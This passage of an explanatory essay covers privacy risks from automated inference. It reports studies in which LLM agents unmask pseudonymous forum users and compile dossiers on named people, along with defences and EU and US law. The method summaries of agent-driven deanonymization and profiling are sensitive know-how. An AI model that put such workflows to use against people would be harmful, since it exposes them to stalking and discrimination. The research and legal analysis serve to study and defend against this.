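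Triage also needs a second check that uses new information. In the example of a million users, suppose reviewers are as accurate as the program and make independent errors. They would confirm 64 of the 80 true cases and about 2,500 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.16% to 2.5%. A third such check would leave 51 true cases and 125 false ones, a precision of 29%, but the process would have missed almost half the people it was meant to find. If reviewers only reread the posts the program has already scored, they will tend to repeat its mistakes and improve precision much less. To do better, they would have to talk to the people flagged, and ten minutes with each of the 50,075 would take about 8,300 hours.

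More than half of the suicides in the pooled studies were among patients whom the programs had classed as low risk. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the programs are too inaccurate to find cases or to decide who receives treatment, and that they do no better than older questionnaires. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, and note that several treatments work without ranking patients first. Their objection is weaker where a service cannot reach everyone, because a ranking may still be better than chance, provided that a low score does not become a reason to refuse help.

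The argument is weaker for visas. Consular officers both review the posts and decide the application, so the closer look and the decision can be the same step. A separate interviewer who had not seen the posts could provide an independent check, but when an applicant was refused, there would still be no outcome to test either judgement against.

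## Privacy costs, legal limits and what people can do

A correct inference about a person can disclose something they withheld, such as their sexual orientation, and they can lose a job or a visa if someone acts on a wrong one. These inferences often rely on other people's data, so one person's consent can expose another. A friend who uploads an address book exposes people who never joined the platform, and the volunteers who gave Kosinski and colleagues their likes and test scores made it possible to score anyone else whose likes are visible.

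More accurate classifiers mislabel fewer people but reveal more private facts. In the earlier example of 10,000 men, a perfect classifier would mislabel nobody, but it would expose all 430 gay men instead of 218. A rule that requires only accuracy therefore does not protect people who want to keep a fact private.

Language models have made such inferences cheap enough to make about ordinary people. Most of the defences available to individuals are weak or become less effective over time. European law restricts sensitive inferences and automated decisions, while US law mostly regulates particular uses.

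### Naming the author of a pseudonymous account

Many people protect themselves by posting under a pseudonym. This has usually been effective because identifying the author took hours of skilled work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do that work.

Researchers can't easily check a guess about who owns a truly anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues therefore chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles, then had an agent with web search try to identify each person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

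The researchers also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. In other tests, a program had to find a person's account in a large pool or match two halves of one user's posting history.

| Task | People sought | Correctly identified | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
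| Name an interviewed scientist by searching the web | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Find a LinkedIn member's account among 89,000 on Hacker News | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments, among 10,000 users | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments in different film forums, among 9,781 users | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method that compares structured lists of attributes found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn members at the same precision. People who wrote more were also easier to match. In the film forums, at 90% precision, the program matched 3.1% of users when the two halves of their writing had one film in common, and 48.1% when they had ten or more.

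The Hacker News users were probably easier to identify than most people, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and trust their precision figures more than their figures for the share of people found. The test on scientists is closer to a real case, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves by comparing each transcript with the person's public record.

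The last three rows also assume that the person sought is somewhere in the pool. If most of the people sought have no account there, precision falls, as it does for any rare outcome. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one version of their method would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. Their test is too small to support this. Precision of 90% would require no more than about one false match per million people without an account, and they tested only 5,000 such people. A single false match among the 5,000 would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the program must have made none. But zero false matches in 5,000 is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%.

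That uncertainty protects people more from an agency trying to unmask thousands of accounts at once than from a stalker or an employer with one target, who can check a single suggested name by hand.

### Dossiers on named people

In December 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent outperforms private detectives. The reports describe *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The agent starts from a known person and writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. These include commercial databases, according to a report on the study for a Russian security site (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*).

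The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each on average. Volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27% thought the contents could do serious harm. One volunteer's dossier contained evidence of an affair he thought he had hidden. Another's gave a home address that he believed was not recorded anywhere online.

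Those ratings do not measure what the agent missed, so the researchers hired three professional investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per person. The agent reached 55% for $16 and 78% for $70, and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. The comparison covers only seven people, and the investigators could not interview anyone or visit places, as they normally would.

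The dossiers also contained mistakes, and 97% of the volunteers found at least one. In a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. At that rate, a dossier with 400 claims would contain about 12 false ones, and the hundreds of true claims around them would make them more believable. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career.

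In *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026), Lacsina reported that the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social accounts.

### Hiding likes

People can try to prevent an inference by removing the evidence for it. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) tested this on likes from 220,489 American volunteers in the myPersonality project, which also supplied Kosinski and colleagues' data. They trained classifiers for gender, politics and sexual orientation, and assumed that an advertiser would target roughly the 5% of people with the highest scores. They looked for the fewest likes a targeted person would have to hide to fall below the cut-off.

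The sets of likes to hide were small, averaging eight for people classified as male, six for Republicans, four for gay men and two for lesbians. But the protection wore off as people liked more things. The data had no dates, so Goethals and colleagues simulated the passage of time by withholding a random half of each person's likes and gradually restoring them. Among people who had hidden the evidence that they were male, 57.6% were still below the cut-off after their likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% were after their likes had doubled.

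Hiding whole categories of likes protected people for longer than hiding individual pages. The researchers used an algorithm to sort all the pages into 50 categories, such as right-wing politics or Christianity, and hid every like in the same category as the revealing ones, including future likes. After the number of likes had doubled, 86.6% of the same group were still protected. The user gets less relevant recommendations as a result. In one example, hiding individual pages removed two of a man's 175 likes, while hiding categories removed 26. Hiding likes also made the classifiers slightly worse at estimating personality, which a user might have wanted a service to estimate accurately.

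Falling below a cut-off also gives a person only weak privacy. The man in the example scored 0.161 for being a Republican, above the cut-off of 0.148. Hiding two page likes lowered his score to 0.140, which took him out of the advertiser's audience. But only about 10% of the people in the data were Republicans, so he still looked more likely than average to be one. The method also needs the platform's cooperation, because users don't know which likes its model relies on, and the platform keeps the likes they hide.

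Removing the label from the options offered to advertisers achieves even less. In 2022, Facebook stopped offering advertisers categories based on sensitive traits. Goethals and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that "Hispanic Culture" had been removed but "Spanish Language" remained.

### Rewriting posts

For *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues asked 240 Americans to rewrite short texts so that a language model could no longer infer a particular fact, such as the writer's age or occupation. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, which was better than Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information, but worse than ChatGPT given the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because rewording usually leaves the clue in place. Replacing specific details with general ones, or making the text ambiguous, worked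 better.

Real users would probably do worse. The researchers told participants which fact to hide, and participants who had to guess what a text revealed did only slightly better than chance. The texts were also short and synthetic, and each was chosen to reveal one fact. A person with 2,000 old posts would first have to find the revealing ones.

Software can automate the work by pairing two language models. One tries to infer private facts from a text and the other edits out the clues, and they repeat this until little can be inferred. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to do both jobs and to judge whether the text still reads well and keeps its meaning. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), methods that simply keep editing tend to ruin the text when they run on small models on the user's own computer. Larger models on a company's servers may do better, but the user then has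 to send the company the text they want to protect. Lermen and colleagues add that even good rewriting leaves some clues.

### Leaving, and adding false information

When people leave a platform, they stop adding posts, but what others reveal about them remains. However, Bagrow and colleagues did not test their 95% estimate on people who had left. Old data may also survive, since contractors' profiles can include deleted messages.

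Leaving a social network also has drawbacks. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median user wanted about $100 to do it. Those who left knew less about the news afterwards, though they reported slightly higher well-being.

Adding false information has been tested less. In the ETH Zurich study, one volunteer planted decoys, including a fictitious girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town, and altered internship dates. The agent noted in its dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring details. According to 爱范儿, only the girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. One volunteer is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because an agent that compares many sources can discard details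 that conflict with the rest.

False likes would have to be well chosen to mislead a classifier. Suppose someone has liked three pages that are each three times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. If the likes are independent evidence, they multiply the odds that the person is a Republican by 27. Adding random likes would leave those odds roughly unchanged, because pages typical of each party tend to cancel out. To offset the original likes, the person would have to like three pages that are each three times as common among Democrats as among Republicans, which would fill their feed with content they do not want.

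A platform or researcher can also add noise to data before publishing it. Differential privacy, the best-known method, adds enough noise to published statistics that nobody can reliably tell whether any one person's record was included. But it does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If the statistics show that people who like certain pages tend to be gay, others can still infer that a man who likes those pages is probably gay, whether or not his record was in the data.

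The remaining defences depend on companies. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk access to user data and that AI companies block attempts to identify anonymous users. They doubt that blocking will work, because the separate steps look like ordinary summarising and searching. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as they do for hacking.

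### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including by predicting their health, preferences, behaviour or movements. An organisation needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must normally inform people whose data it obtained from others, including, in principle, people who never joined a platform. People can object to profiling based on legitimate interests, and the organisation must stop if the purpose is direct marketing.

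EU law forbids processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice decided that the ban also covers inferred facts. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partner's name online. The Court held that the name was itself sensitive data if readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

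The Court extended this in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. It also held that clicking a like button makes sensitive data public only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to everyone. In 2024 it also held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. A company that used likes to infer sexual orientation, as Kosinski and colleagues did, would therefore need an exception to the ban even for the men it labelled wrongly.

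The GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice closed a loophole in this rule in Case C-634/21 (2023). After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

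The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells personality scores to employers, if the employers mostly follow them. It would seldom apply to the order of posts in a feed, because one ranking rarely affects anyone significantly. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, bars platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special categories of data, and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

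Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. It covers predictions of who will offend, so it does not apply to a model such as Heller and colleagues', which predicts who will be shot. The Act also excludes all systems used only for national security. Risk assessments that combine profiling with other evidence are "high-risk" under the Act, so providers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

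In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Data would count as personal for an organisation only if the organisation has means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. A company holding pseudonymous posts could argue that it has no such means, but that is harder to maintain when an attempt to identify someone costs $1 to $4. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities urged legislators to reject this change.

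The package would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, and would let AI developers keep some sensitive data if removing it took disproportionate effort. A leaked earlier draft would have limited special categories to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone much of C-184/20, but the published proposal omitted that limit. The Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

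Enforcement against companies outside the EU is difficult. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 for building its database of faces, and the company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unlawful.

### US law

The United States has no general federal law on profiling, but its courts recognise that gathering scattered facts can invade privacy even when each one is observable. As Paleka and colleagues note, US law recognises "practical obscurity", the privacy that information has because it is hard to find, and courts have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment. But that amendment limits only the government, and people usually have little constitutional protection for what they post publicly.

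The strongest federal rules on private profiles apply to particular uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports used to make decisions about someone's credit, insurance or employment. Companies that sell such reports must let people dispute errors and must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible. In 2012 Spokeo, a website that compiled profiles from sources including social networks, paid $800,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint that it had marketed the profiles to recruiters without following the Act.

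A lawsuit against the same company showed how hard it can be to get redress for a wrong profile. Thomas Robins said that Spokeo had described him as a married, affluent father with a graduate degree, and that none of this was true. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that he could not sue over a breach of the Act unless it had caused him concrete harm. In 2017 an appeals court found that it had caused such harm.

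The FTC can also act against unfair practices in general. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion drawn from their location records. The company agreed to an order restricting the use of such data.

State laws go further, and some cover inferences. California treats the inferences a business uses to build a profile as personal information. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can demand to see these inferences, even those drawn from public sources, though a business need not reveal its algorithm. Colorado requires consent for most inferences about health, religion or sexual orientation. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and most of these let people opt out of profiling for important decisions such as loans and jobs. Minnesota also lets people ask why a profiling decision went against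 them and have it reconsidered if the data were wrong.

These laws generally don't count political opinions as sensitive data, although likes and posts can reveal them fairly well. Most also exempt information that people have made public, so they offer little protection against dossiers built from public pages.

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until the start of 2027 to offer notices and opt-outs. Since August, data brokers have also had to process deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website. They no longer have to contact hundreds of companies, but the site does not cover the data that a platform collects from its own users. A Maryland ban on food retailers using personal data to charge customers different prices took effect on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others’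 secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026).

### Should people have a right over inferences?

Existing rights don't work well for inferences. Someone can correct a wrong address by showing a bill, but it is hard to prove that a predicted 70% chance of leaving a job is wrong. The right to challenge automated decisions doesn't help a person who hasn't yet been refused anything, even if a false label is affecting which advertisements and job offers they get or what others suspect them of.

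In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed new duties for inferences that are hard to verify and could damage someone's privacy, reputation or prospects. An organisation would have to explain beforehand why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference for its purpose, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

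The reliability requirement would make vendors such as millionways back up their accuracy claims. Regulators could ask for a product's precision in the population where customers will use it.

One objection to limiting inferences is that people constantly draw conclusions about one another, and a law against doing so comes close to a law against thinking. Such a law also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated the creation and sharing of information as speech. The objection is strongest against a right to prevent inferences altogether. It is weaker against rules on using them to refuse a loan, since lenders already have to explain their refusals.

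A right to correct inferences could also reduce the privacy it is meant to protect. A man whom a platform has wrongly labelled gay can correct the label only by telling the platform his orientation. The right doesn't help a man whose label is accurate. A right to have the inference deleted without giving a reason avoids both problems, but the platform can infer the same thing again later, as happened to the people who hid their likes.

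Deciding which data are sensitive is also difficult. If any fact that could reveal a person's sexual orientation counts, then liking Britney Spears counts, and almost anything else might too. A broad reading of C-184/20 would bring most behavioural data under the strictest rules, while a narrow one would let a company infer anything as long as it didn't record the label. Regulating what an organisation does with the data is more workable. Under this approach, targeting an advertisement at people whom a model scores as likely to be gay would need explicit consent, even if the word "gay" appeared nowhere in the system.

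Restrictions can also block helpful inferences. Facebook left the EU out when it expanded its suicide alerts, probably because of the rules on health data. Some hospitals also use health predictions to choose which patients to telephone. The GDPR already allows exceptions for medical care and for protecting someone's life, so these cases mainly support making the exceptions clearer.

Individual rights protect people least from data that others supply about them. Someone with no account can't easily object to an inference they don't know exists, and refusing consent has no effect if their friends agree. A ban on building profiles of people without accounts, or on using uploaded address books for anything except finding friends, would protect non-users without requiring them to do anything.

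Finally, a right over inferences only helps if there is an organisation that people can hold to it. A jealous former partner who pays $100 for a dossier does not publish a privacy policy or answer access requests. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, which might cover the dossier, depending on what the person did with it. Laws against stalking and harassment may apply, but usually only after the harm has begun. Obligations on the companies that sell the agents and the databases those agents search could apply before then.
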